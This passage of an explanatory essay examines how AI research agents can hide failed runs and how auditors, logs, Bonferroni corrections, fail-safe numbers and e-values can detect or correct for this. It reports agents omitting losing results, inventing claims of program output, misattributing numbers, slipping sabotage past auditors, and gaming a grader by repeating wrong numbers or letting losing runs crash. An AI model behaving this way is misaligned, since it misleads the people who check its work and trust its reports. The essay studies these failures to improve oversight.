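| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

The last row is the closest to a run log, but it probably overstates how many systems release one. An execution trace records what the system did, while a seed only helps someone repeat a run they already know about, so it can't be used to find unreported runs. The survey counts systems that release either one, so the share with a released log could be well below 38%.

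The figure for selection is even less reliable. A second person recoded ten of the systems and agreed with the first on released materials in 90% of cases, but on selection in only 60%. Some disagreement was inevitable because the second person read only the abstracts, which rarely cover such details. Ding and colleagues treat the selection figure as a rough indication. They also did not test whether the released code still works.

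More developers describe their selection than release traces. Writing a sentence about selection takes much less work than cleaning and publishing a log, but readers can't check the sentence without the log.

### Records that a model writes

Trehan and Chopra draw the lesson "Log Everything" from their four attempts. They recommend storing the model's responses and every measurement that might matter. They also had the coding agent end each session by writing a summary of the work completed, the decisions made and the files changed, and they told it never to delete or overwrite earlier summaries.

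These session summaries helped the agent remember what it had done, but as evidence they resemble the scientist's notebook, because the agent decides which work to mention and the ban on overwriting is only an instruction. Trehan and Chopra found the same weakness in other files. Models that judged experiments from the agent's reports instead of the raw logs declared success despite clear failures. They advise evaluating results from the raw data.

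More ambitiously, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the paper itself with an "agent-native research artifact", a folder of linked files that other agents can search and execute. Its four parts hold the claims and reasoning, the code, the raw results, and a branching history of the project. In that history, a dead end has its own entry with the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned.

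Liu and colleagues argue that earlier remedies such as journals for negative results struggled because documentation was extra work that nobody rewarded. When researchers work through an agent, most of the process already exists as text. At the end of each session, a model reviews the conversation, outputs and code changes and records the important events. It labels each event by origin so that readers can see whether the idea came from the researcher or the agent.

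Keeping the failures could be useful in practice. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total dollar cost. An agent that could look up earlier dead ends might avoid paying for them again. In their tests, agents given the new format answered 93.7% of questions about a project correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the paper and its code. Reproduction success rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. On open-ended tasks, the record of failures sped up progress, but it sometimes kept a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried.

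Those tests measure how useful the artifact is to another agent, and an artifact can be useful even if half the failures are missing. A model writes the history by summarizing the session, and it may omit a failed run as unimportant. The proposed review process checks for projects with no dead ends, but only to advise the human reviewers, so such a project can still pass. The artifact would be much stronger evidence if it came with the harness log, because readers could then compare the dead ends in the history with the list of launches.

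Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, built a system that keeps the state of a project in plain text files under version control, with comment histories that agents can add to but not edit. The agents that run the experiments can't write to these files, so a managing agent keeps the record. If a task uses up its allowed number of attempts, the system marks it as blocked even if the agent considers it complete. The resulting paper reported that one of its forecasting hypotheses had failed on all four time horizons. Separating the worker from the record-keeper removes one opportunity to leave something out, although a model still writes the entries.

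### What stays outside the log

A model can drop results without recording why, so the log might contain forty results and the report only five, with no reason given for the difference. A reader deciding how far to trust the five can tolerate this gap, because correcting for the omissions depends more on the run count and the missing results than on the reason they were dropped. The gap is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to fix the cause. Replaying the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, can at least measure how strongly the results influenced its choice.

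Runs outside the harness are a worse problem for the reader because the agent's log doesn't include them. An operator might try an idea on a laptop for a month, find a version that works and only then launch the agent on it. The agent's log would be complete, but it would begin with a success. Bills from a cloud computing company offer a partial check, since the company has no stake in the result. If the company billed for 900 hours of computing and the log accounts for only 300, the operator should explain the difference. Operators who use their own machines don't receive these bills, so readers can't check their logs this way.

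Operators also have legitimate reasons to keep logs private, because a log can contain patient data, passwords or a company's code. Kirgis and colleagues released the agent logs for one of their two projects but withheld the detailed logs for the other, because the human researchers' paper on the same question was not yet public. An operator in this position could deposit a hash of the log at the time, then publish the log later and show that it hadn't changed. Until then, the operator could release just the list of launches with each run's status and main result, which would disclose the run count without the messages or the code.

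### The operator's file drawer

Suppose the operator gives the same question to ten agents, each with its own harness, and publishes the one project that worked. That project's log is complete, its hashes match and all forty runs are accounted for. The other nine projects also have complete logs, but nobody outside will see them. The operator can deposit ten hashes and reveal one, so depositing hashes helps only if whoever holds them knows that all ten came from the same operator and asks about the other nine.

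The developers' account of AI Scientist v2's workshop papers shows how much selection can take place at this level. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to favour practical applications and got about twenty more. People chose three of these roughly forty ideas. The system worked through each one several times with different random seeds, writing a complete manuscript each time, and people submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Only one passed review, with an average score of 6.33 out of 10, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

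Lu and colleagues, writing about the same experiment, add that they submitted to no other venue, which rules out unreported rejections from elsewhere. They say they chose manuscripts that fit the workshop, had working code and were correctly formatted. None of these criteria favours positive findings, and the successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had not worked.

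The selection still affects what we can infer from the success, because one acceptance in three is the rate for manuscripts that people had already picked as the best of several. Yamada and colleagues don't give the number of manuscripts per idea. If it was five, the system wrote fifteen, and we know the fate of only three. The team says openly that it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper and left the success rate for later work. It compares its choice to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Most of the null studies in Franco's sample were never written up, whereas the work left out here includes complete manuscripts.

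Ding and colleagues count AI Scientist v2 among the 16 systems that disclose their attempts and selection. Evidently, a system can qualify even if its account of how people chose its manuscripts doesn't include a full count of them.

Companies that test AI models also have a file drawer, even when no research agent is involved. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes for the better one determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the period before Meta released its Llama 4 models, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also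 enters models on the site, as the paper discloses.

Picking the best score inflates it, as choosing by test score does, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone would produce a difference of this size. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues could not see the versions' scores, so the benefit to Meta is unknown.

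All the records existed in this case. The Arena had the votes for every private version, and the companies knew how many they had entered. Readers of the leaderboard saw one score per released model and could not learn how many private versions had been entered before it. A perfect log of each version's training would not have helped them.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. The Arena could enforce this because every vote passes through its site, so it has a full list of the versions tested, as the FDA had of the antidepressant trials. An operator who launches ten research projects on private machines doesn't have to involve anyone else. Unless the operator must declare each project before it starts, only the operator has a complete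 list, and the operator has a reason to leave some projects out.

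## What auditors find when they read the logs

A run log is useful only if an auditor reads it. The auditor, who may be a person or another language model, has to decide whether the runs missing from a report would change its conclusions, which can't be determined just by checking that the log is complete.

### From the list of runs to a verdict

The classifier project had 40 launches, 31 finished runs and five reported ones. The auditor begins with the harness's list of launches and notes what each run tested, on which data, and how it ended. Doing this before reading the report is safer, because the report can influence the check. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tried to reproduce published social science results. Agents with access to the original paper were slightly more accurate overall,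 but when materials were missing they sometimes just returned the paper's numbers.

The auditor then takes the report's claims one at a time and finds the runs behind each. If the report gives an average gain of two points over five runs, the auditor opens the five result files, recomputes the average and checks that the code that produced them implements the method described in the report. Finding the right number somewhere in the log isn't enough, because it may be attributed to the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. Many of the suspect numbers were real results that the agents had misattributed, and only a minority had no source.

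After checking what the agent reported, the auditor goes through the 26 finished runs the agent left out to see which are relevant to the claim. Suppose 12 were short trials on a small part of the data, and the other 14 made the same comparison as the five reported runs, with the new method losing every time. The new method would then have won five of 19 comparisons.

There may be a good reason for leaving out some of those 14, so the auditor asks for it and looks for evidence that it predates the result. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist on which developers state the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. An auditor who has the log can check whether that rule would have picked these five runs.

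Whether an exclusion is legitimate can depend on when the reason for it was recorded. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) includes two test cases in which a researcher asks a model to drop three contaminated samples, which moves the p-value from 0.0896 to below 0.05. In one, the lab notebook has a time-stamped note of the contamination and the registered plan allows the exclusion. In the other, the same deletion is misconduct because neither document mentions contamination.

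*RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting misconduct by research agents, requires its auditor to judge a run by the purpose the agent stated when starting it, whatever the agent called it later. If the agent launched a run as a full comparison and relabelled it a pilot after it lost, the auditor still counts it as a full comparison. The auditor also may not dismiss a concern merely because the agent disclosed it. That seems too strict for selective reporting, since a report that discloses the losing runs is no longer selective.

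### The same auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs help, using projects from the two research systems whose selection scores they had tested. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, they inserted it by hand. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

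The auditor was a single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each case it received a description of one fault, rules for detecting it, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. It answered yes or no and gave an explanation.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
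| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection of results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about chance, to 74.0%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later version of the study with figures of 53.7% and 81.5%.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk and showed a model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged clean runs just as often because these faults didn't change the reply. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. These results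 may not carry over to research projects, which are far less tidy than a support desk.

Post-hoc selection is the fault closest to the file drawer. Auditors detected it more than twice as often when they had the logs, with hardly any change in false alarms, as one would expect if the paper doesn't contain the evidence. Luo and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for the improvement on every fault, but the table doesn't support this for post-hoc selection. Correct answers rose from 107 to 140 out of 200, which gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the improvement is still unlikely to be luck.

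The auditor missed a third of these cases even with access to all the material. Its instructions may partly explain this. The first rule for post-hoc selection is to check whether the reported test score is much higher than the training and validation scores, which is only one symptom. An agent that reported the best of forty runs could have high training, validation and test scores. The published prompt also ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently left over from another prompt. This could have confused the model if the team used the prompt in that form.

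Real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers checked the claims in papers from an automated research system against the code, logs and raw outputs. They flagged fabricated results 21 times and judged 16 of these to be integrity violations. They flagged invented methods or baselines 22 times and judged 20 of these to be violations. People can therefore find such faults in the records, but these counts don't show how many they missed.

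### What a flag is worth

Half of the cases in Luo's experiment had the fault, which is useful for measuring an auditor but probably unlike the mix of papers a journal receives. Suppose a journal audits 1,000 reports, 10% of which involve post-hoc selection, with the same detection and false alarm rates.

| | With logs and code | Paper alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged (of 100) | 67 | 32 |
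| Sound reports flagged (of 900) | 243 | 225 |
| Chance that a flagged report is faulty | 22% | 12% |
| Chance that an unflagged report is faulty | 5% | 9% |

With logs, about 22% of flags are correct. A journal that punished every flagged operator would punish more than three innocent operators for each guilty one. For 90% of flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% while the detection rate stayed the same.

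The audit does much better as a way of choosing which reports to examine more closely. The journal would find one faulty report in every four or five it followed up, compared with one in ten if it picked at random. Without logs, the audit is hardly worth doing, because a flag raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to 12%, and a clean verdict lowers it only to 9%.

A second audit would help if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. With the same error rates, a report flagged twice would then be faulty about 41% of the time. But the same model rereading the same log will probably repeat many of its mistakes, so the follow-up should be a different kind of check, such as asking the operator for the missing results or rerunning the comparison. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing* notes that audits have led researchers to correct their papers and code, but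 that auditors can also mistakenly condemn a correct result. Both are reasons to contact the operator before deciding on a sanction.

When following up on a flag, a person can check five specific commands much faster than a general accusation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a test in which a monitor reads an agent's full record and must list, by number, the commands the agent used to cheat on its score.

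An auditor with these error rates is more useful in training. It can be good enough to train with even if it is too unreliable to justify punishing anyone, because training averages over many reports, while a sanction falls on one operator. In the earlier model, omission benefits an agent on balance when d > (q − f)L, where d is the gain from omission, q is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and L is the penalty. For post-hoc selection, q − f is 0.40 with logs and 0.07 without. If d is 0.2 and L is 1, omission leaves the agent worse off when the grader has logs and better off when it doesn't.

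### Sound reports with opposite conclusions

Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its analysis is sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how much this judgement reveals about selection. They gave each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and a short statement of belief on one side or the other. They asked every agent to use its best statistical judgement. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, giving 160 reports.

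An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the analyses (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis. They didn't know that agents had written the analyses or what beliefs the agents had been given. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The experts often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40, so a pass is not proof of quality. But the AI reviewer's pass rate did not differ significantly between agents given one belief and agents given the other on any question.

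Among the reports that passed, agents with opposing beliefs still reached systematically different conclusions. On the immigration question, they did so even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. In the experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, a stated belief had little effect. One possible reason is that Miao's agents had to produce a hundred results and pick one, which gave their beliefs more opportunity to affect the conclusion.

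The reviewers did what Miao and colleagues asked, which was to judge whether an error made the estimate untrustworthy. They saw a summary about as detailed as a normal publication, with no sign that 99 other models existed. The log recorded those models and shows how the reports diverged. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they explored, and the analyses they finally reported favored their assigned beliefs more than the average result from the last round did. A journal that relies on a clean methodological review would miss both the unreported models and this drift.

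### Tools that link claims to evidence

Developers have started to automate matching claims to runs. The simplest tool is a script that compares every number in the paper with the result files. Chen and colleagues ran one on the paper their system had written, and it reproduced all 77 quantitative claims.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured what such a check can miss by making a faulty copy of each of 74 correct scientific calculations. The report, the results file and the run log disagreed somewhere in 49 copies, and all three showed the same wrong result in the other 25. The automated check flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones. A language model that read the files four times flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though two of those flags rested on wrong calculations.

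The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean items. Eight of these flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, which leaves four false alarms, or about 5%. That is much lower than the 27% in Luo's experiment, but the files were small, and checking a calculation is easier than judging why a run is missing.

Checking a larger project takes more than comparing numbers. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool that copies an agent's session record unchanged and then has a model add links showing which command produced which table, which test checked which file, and which table supports which claim. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back to the original record. Kim and colleagues caution that the links, unlike the copied record, are a model's interpretation. Their worked examples show how the tool operates, but not how many more faults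 a reviewer would find with it.

Some claims can't be linked to any evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited claims from four research systems, including their own, and labelled each one supported, mismatched or unverifiable. With a fixed audit budget, 7% of the records from their own system were unverifiable, compared with 42% to 59% for the other three. The ranking deserves some caution because the developers of one system ran the comparison and each system made different claims.

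Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search for further evidence on all 198 unverifiable records. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35, and could not settle 28. When people reviewed 20 of the automated labels, they changed six, all to "supported". A claim without a visible source is therefore a reason to ask for records, but usually not a sign that the result is wrong.

None of these tools finds unreported runs by itself. *ScientistOne* (2026) scores a paper by the share of its numerical claims that match an entry in the experiment log. The classifier report could score 100%, because its five good runs are all in the log. These tools start from a claim and look for its evidence, so they miss runs that the paper doesn't report. An auditor also has to list every finished run that no claim refers to, which would be easy with a set of links like LEDGER's.

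### When the agent explains itself

Logs usually include the agent's own account of its work. Some of it may be false, and auditors will be tempted to rely on it because it is the easiest part to read. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' written answers for statements that a program had run and returned a result. Two experts reviewed the ten cases that survived an automated screening and confirmed that the models had invented all ten. The search relied on particular wording, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Auditors can catch such false claims fairly easily because the log has no matching tool call.

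An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. Two of the agents that Miao and colleagues studied saw nearly the same small negative estimates in the immigration data. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimates, and it switched to models that adjust for those differences. A statistician could defend the adjustment, but the second agent's explanation doesn't show whether it would have raised the same objection to a positive estimate.

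An auditor can test an agent's stated reason for excluding results by checking whether the agent applied it to winning results too. Suppose the stated reason for excluding eight losing versions of a classifier is that they used too little training data. The auditor can then look for winning versions that used just as little. If the report includes one, the stated reason doesn't explain why the agent excluded the losing versions.

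### The cost of reading, and of being predictable

The project behind Chen's four-page paper used 1,625 model calls and 203 million tokens (word fragments). Much of that was repeated text, but at least 6.7 million tokens did not come from the cache that handles repeats. Reading those at 250 words a minute would take a person more than 300 hours. Human auditors will have to sample the log or rely on tools and other models to choose passages, and either method can miss something.

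Auditors who read the logs closely can still miss sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave people full records, AI help and 90 minutes per project. Their suspicion scores ranked a deliberately sabotaged project above an honest one only 59% of the time.

A model can easily reread a log, and it catches more errors when it does. On ordinary programming problems, Dong's auditor caught 10.7% of defective programs in one reading and 30.0% over eight, but by then it had also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The defective programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so their defects were harder than average to catch.

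The auditor may also share the agent's blind spots. *ARIS* (2026), another research system, uses a reviewer with no memory of the project to check the paper's numbers, and recommends a model from a different family. Dong's system requires a different vendor. This is sensible, but Dong's results don't show how much it helps. A model from the same vendor as the one that wrote the programs had a detection rate 26 percentage points lower than the outside auditor's, but it also raised far fewer false alarms. When Dong also counted minor objections as flags, the same-vendor model caught more.

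If a developer includes an auditor's verdicts in an agent's training reward, training favours whatever the auditor overlooks. An agent trained against a script that checks whether numbers match across files could earn more reward by writing the same wrong number in every file. If the auditor ignores crashed runs, the agent could earn more by letting losing runs crash. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a related weakness in AI paper reviewers, which accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions.

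Developers can keep some auditors out of training and use them only for spot checks, so the agent can't adapt to them. They can also rely more on the harness's list of launches, which the agent doesn't write. Readers can count the launches to see how many chances the agent had to get the reported result by luck.

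## How many hidden runs it takes to produce a convincing result

Suppose the new training method for the image classifier makes no difference, and the agent tests each of its forty versions against the old method at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of a null result. If the tests are independent, all forty come out null with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so the agent gets at least one false positive 87% of the time. For N runs the chance is

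1 − 0.95ᴺ,

which is about 51% for 14 runs and 99.4% for 100.

More runs also make the best result look stronger. The last column below gives the average best result when each run is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero.

| Runs, none with a real effect | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives | Average best result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
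| 14 | 51% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 87% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50 | 3.2 |

A benchmark score depends partly on the random seed. If a method truly scores 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point between seeds, the best of 1,000 seeds will average about 91.6%. An agent that compares that seed with an ordinary run of an equally good method will report a gain of about 1.6 points. If it were the only run, a result that far from the average would have a p-value below 0.001. Most of this inflation appears within the first 40 seeds, the best of which will average about 1.1 points too high.

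Real runs are rarely independent. Forty versions of a classifier may share most of their code, the test images and a single run of the old method, so they tend to beat the old method together or fail to beat it together. This lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but it also means that false positives come in batches. If the old method got an unlucky seed, most of the forty could beat it, and the agent could report many successes.

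### The winner's curse

Statisticians call the inflation of a selected score the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions and the system scores them on a small set of questions. The best one replaces the current version if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions not used in the selection.

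When the system selected versions using 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. One lucky answer among 16 adds more than six points, so a small test makes it easy to pick a version because it got lucky.

After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they competed with. A rewrite that is worse than the current version by one standard error will still win about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain will average about half a standard error, so the change is logged as an improvement even though it made the system worse.

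A search can also reduce the selection error almost to zero without improving predictions for a new model. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It tried 34 methods and tested each on data from six models. The error on those models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

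### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Readers of human science usually don't know N either, so Rosenthal asked how large the file drawer would have to be to overturn the published conclusion. His answer is now called the fail-safe number, and *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) explains it.

Take k published studies and express each result as a Z score, its distance from zero in standard errors. If there is no effect, each Z is a draw from a standard bell curve, and so is the sum of the scores divided by √k. Now add N hidden studies whose Z scores average zero. The sum, ΣZ, stays the same but the divisor grows to √(k + N). The combined result stops being significant when

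ΣZ / √(k + N) = Z_α,

where Z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Solving for N gives

N = (ΣZ)² / Z_α² − k.

Rosenthal suggested that readers need not worry much about the file drawer if the fail-safe number exceeds 5k + 10, where k is the number of published studies. For ten published studies, the threshold is 60. The rule was reassuring because few fields were likely to have that many unpublished studies. In 1978 he and Donald Rubin had applied the method to 345 studies of how one person's expectations influence another. They got a fail-safe number of 65,122 and thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed.

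The rule fails if agents carry out 200 runs in which every true effect is zero. About 10 will clear the 5% threshold. The average Z score beyond 1.645 is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by 0.05, or 0.103 / 0.05 ≈ 2.06. The ten scores therefore add up to about 20.63, and the formula gives

20.63² / 1.645² − 10 ≈ 147.

This is far above 60, so a reader who follows the rule will trust ten false positives. The drawer actually holds 190 hidden runs, more than the 147 needed, but the reader can't see them, and a drawer that large counts as implausible under the rule.

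The formula also overstates how many hidden runs it takes. It assumes that their Z scores average zero, but if all 200 average zero and the ten highest are missing, the other 190 must average slightly less. Their mean is −0.103 / 0.95, or about −0.1086, so every hidden run pulls the total down. The statisticians Iyengar and Greenhouse put this mean into the equation in 1988:

(20.63 − 0.1086N) / √(10 + N) = 1.645.

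The solution is about 62, less than half of Rosenthal's figure. If a reader recovered all 190 hidden runs, the total would fall to zero.

The gap between the real file drawer and Rosenthal's number widens as false positives accumulate. At the 5% level there are about 19 hidden null runs for each published false positive, so the real drawer grows in proportion to the number of published false positives, k, while Rosenthal's number grows with k². Six published false positives, the expected yield of 120 runs, are already enough to pass his rule. If all of the 345 studies were false positives, 6,900 studies in total would have been enough to produce them by chance.

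That last calculation comes from a manuscript by Darlington, according to *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008). *Psychological Bulletin*, which had published Rosenthal's article, rejected the manuscript in 1981 and a similar one by Thomas in 1988. Schonemann and Scargle regard these rejections as a case of publication bias. Even so, Fragkos and colleagues report that the fail-safe number was the second most common check for publication bias in psychology and ecology, after funnel plots.

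### How fast agents can fill the drawer

Even 62 hidden studies would be a lot for human researchers. TESS, which many teams shared, ran 249 studies in 11 years. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research system was told to find an open problem and improve on the best known result. It finished in 1 hour and 42 minutes for $9.86, and reported that it had only tied the existing record. At that rate, 200 projects would cost about $2,000, and an operator running 50 at a time would finish them all in under seven hours.

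This is only a rough guide. The project was a search for a mathematical object that a program could check exactly, so luck could not produce a false record. Training an image classifier may take much longer, and laboratory work may take even longer. But analyses of existing data can take far less time. In some experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent spent up to 157,000 times as long choosing an analysis as the finished code took to run.

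Published counts mix up agents, runs and analyses, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more within one project.

| Work | Agents | What each agent tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, one 20-round loop | 1 | 80 rewritten instructions | 80 runs |
| *cua-speedrun* | 1 | 34 prediction methods | 34 runs |
| Miao and colleagues | 160 | 100 statistical models | 16,000 analyses |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, immigration data | 60 | About 14 analyses on average | 811 analyses |
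| Gunsilius and colleagues, minimum wage data with shuffled treatment | 200 | 12 to 1,252 tests | Not stated |

N should include every result the agent could have reported in place of the one it chose. Setting N to 160, the number of agents, would miss 99% of the analyses. Counting all 16,000 analyses would overstate N, because a hundred models of the same data overlap heavily and the agents split their work between four questions.

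We can estimate an effective number of tests by solving the first formula for it. On simulated data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding 54% of the time. An agent that always reports a significant result when it has one would reach that rate with about 15 independent tests. The same calculation gives 41 tests for GPT-6.1-Sol and 76 for GPT-6-Luna, which found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets. Yet in reports where they corrected for multiple tests, Sol, Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted a median of 312 to 378 tests. Overlap between tests must explain part of the difference. The agents may also have passed over some significant results.

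### Guessing the drawer from what came out

Researchers use funnel plots and p-curves to infer missing results from the published ones. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against the study's size. Estimates from small studies scatter more widely than those from large ones, so a complete set forms a funnel, and a gap among the small studies suggests that null results are missing. An agent's forty runs often use the same amount of data, so their results don't form a funnel. If the agent reports only one run, the plot has a single point.

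A p-curve shows how the p-values of significant results are distributed between 0 and 0.05. If no effect exists and researchers publish every significant result, the values are spread evenly, with about a fifth below 0.01. A real effect produces more very small values. The ten false positives from the 200 null runs would give a roughly flat curve, so a p-curve would do better here than the fail-safe number, although a curve based on only ten values would be noisy.

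The p-curve fails when each report contains the best result of a long search. If every agent makes 100 independent null runs and reports only the smallest p-value, about 64% of the significant p-values reported will be below 0.01, so the curve will look like evidence of a real effect. Agents don't always search this way. When Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyse subsamples of the minimum wage data, its reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, which a p-curve would reveal. A reader who has only the published values can't tell which kind of search produced them.

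### Corrections that need the run count

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of runs, N. With forty runs, the winning classifier needs a p-value below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the runs overlap. But if the agent reports only one run, a p-value of 0.03 still looks significant. Readers usually had to take a human author's word for N, whereas an agent's harness can supply it if its log of launches is complete.

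The Bonferroni correction becomes harsh when many effects are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by N, and accepts everything up to that point. If 20 of 200 runs have p-values of 0.005 or less, all 20 pass, because 0.05 × 20 / 200 = 0.005, whereas Bonferroni would require each to have a p-value of 0.00025 or less. On average, no more than about one in twenty of such findings should be false. The procedure requires the result of every run, so a list of launches is not enough.

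Both methods work best when someone could have written down the list of tests before seeing the data. An agent usually decides what to try next from what it has just found, so different data would have led to a different list. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the minimum wage data and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they replayed the agent on subsamples of the data, between 25% and 36% of the replays reported an analysis that was not among the 26. The replays reported 129 different analyses in total, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 would raise 0.027 to 1. The list of 26 was therefore too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it had already made the result non-significant. Their own correction, which measures how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on the data, gave a p-value of 0.053.

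A complete log gives the right number of tests (N) if the agent planned all forty versions in advance, but only a minimum if the agent changed course during the search. Counting every logged run also treats near-copies as separate tests, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary.

Readers can't rely on the agent to make the correction. In the simulations without real effects, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but none of the four gave the corrected p-value as the headline result.

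### Evidence that shrinks with every failure

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that doesn't need to fix the number of tests in advance. One agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis, another tests it, and the system converts each p-value into an e-value. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most one dollar. POPPER uses the conversion

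e = κp^(κ−1),

with κ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together, as if the agent staked all its winnings on the next bet. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α.

In an example about whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune protein, κ is evidently 0.5, so a test with p-value p multiplies the running total by e = 0.5 / √p. The first test gave p = 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the printed totals imply that it halved the running total. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1.

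If the hypothesis is false, the total has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however many tests the agent runs. A null result with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, so each such failure makes 10 harder to reach. This method suits agents better than a fixed list does, because an agent can decide after each result whether to run another test.

The guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis in every test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. The agent must also choose each test without having seen the data it will use, which is why POPPER's design agent sees only table and column names. The decision to stop may depend only on results already in hand, and every e-value must enter the product. Leaving out the two failures in the ZAP70 example would raise the product from about 31 to 123.

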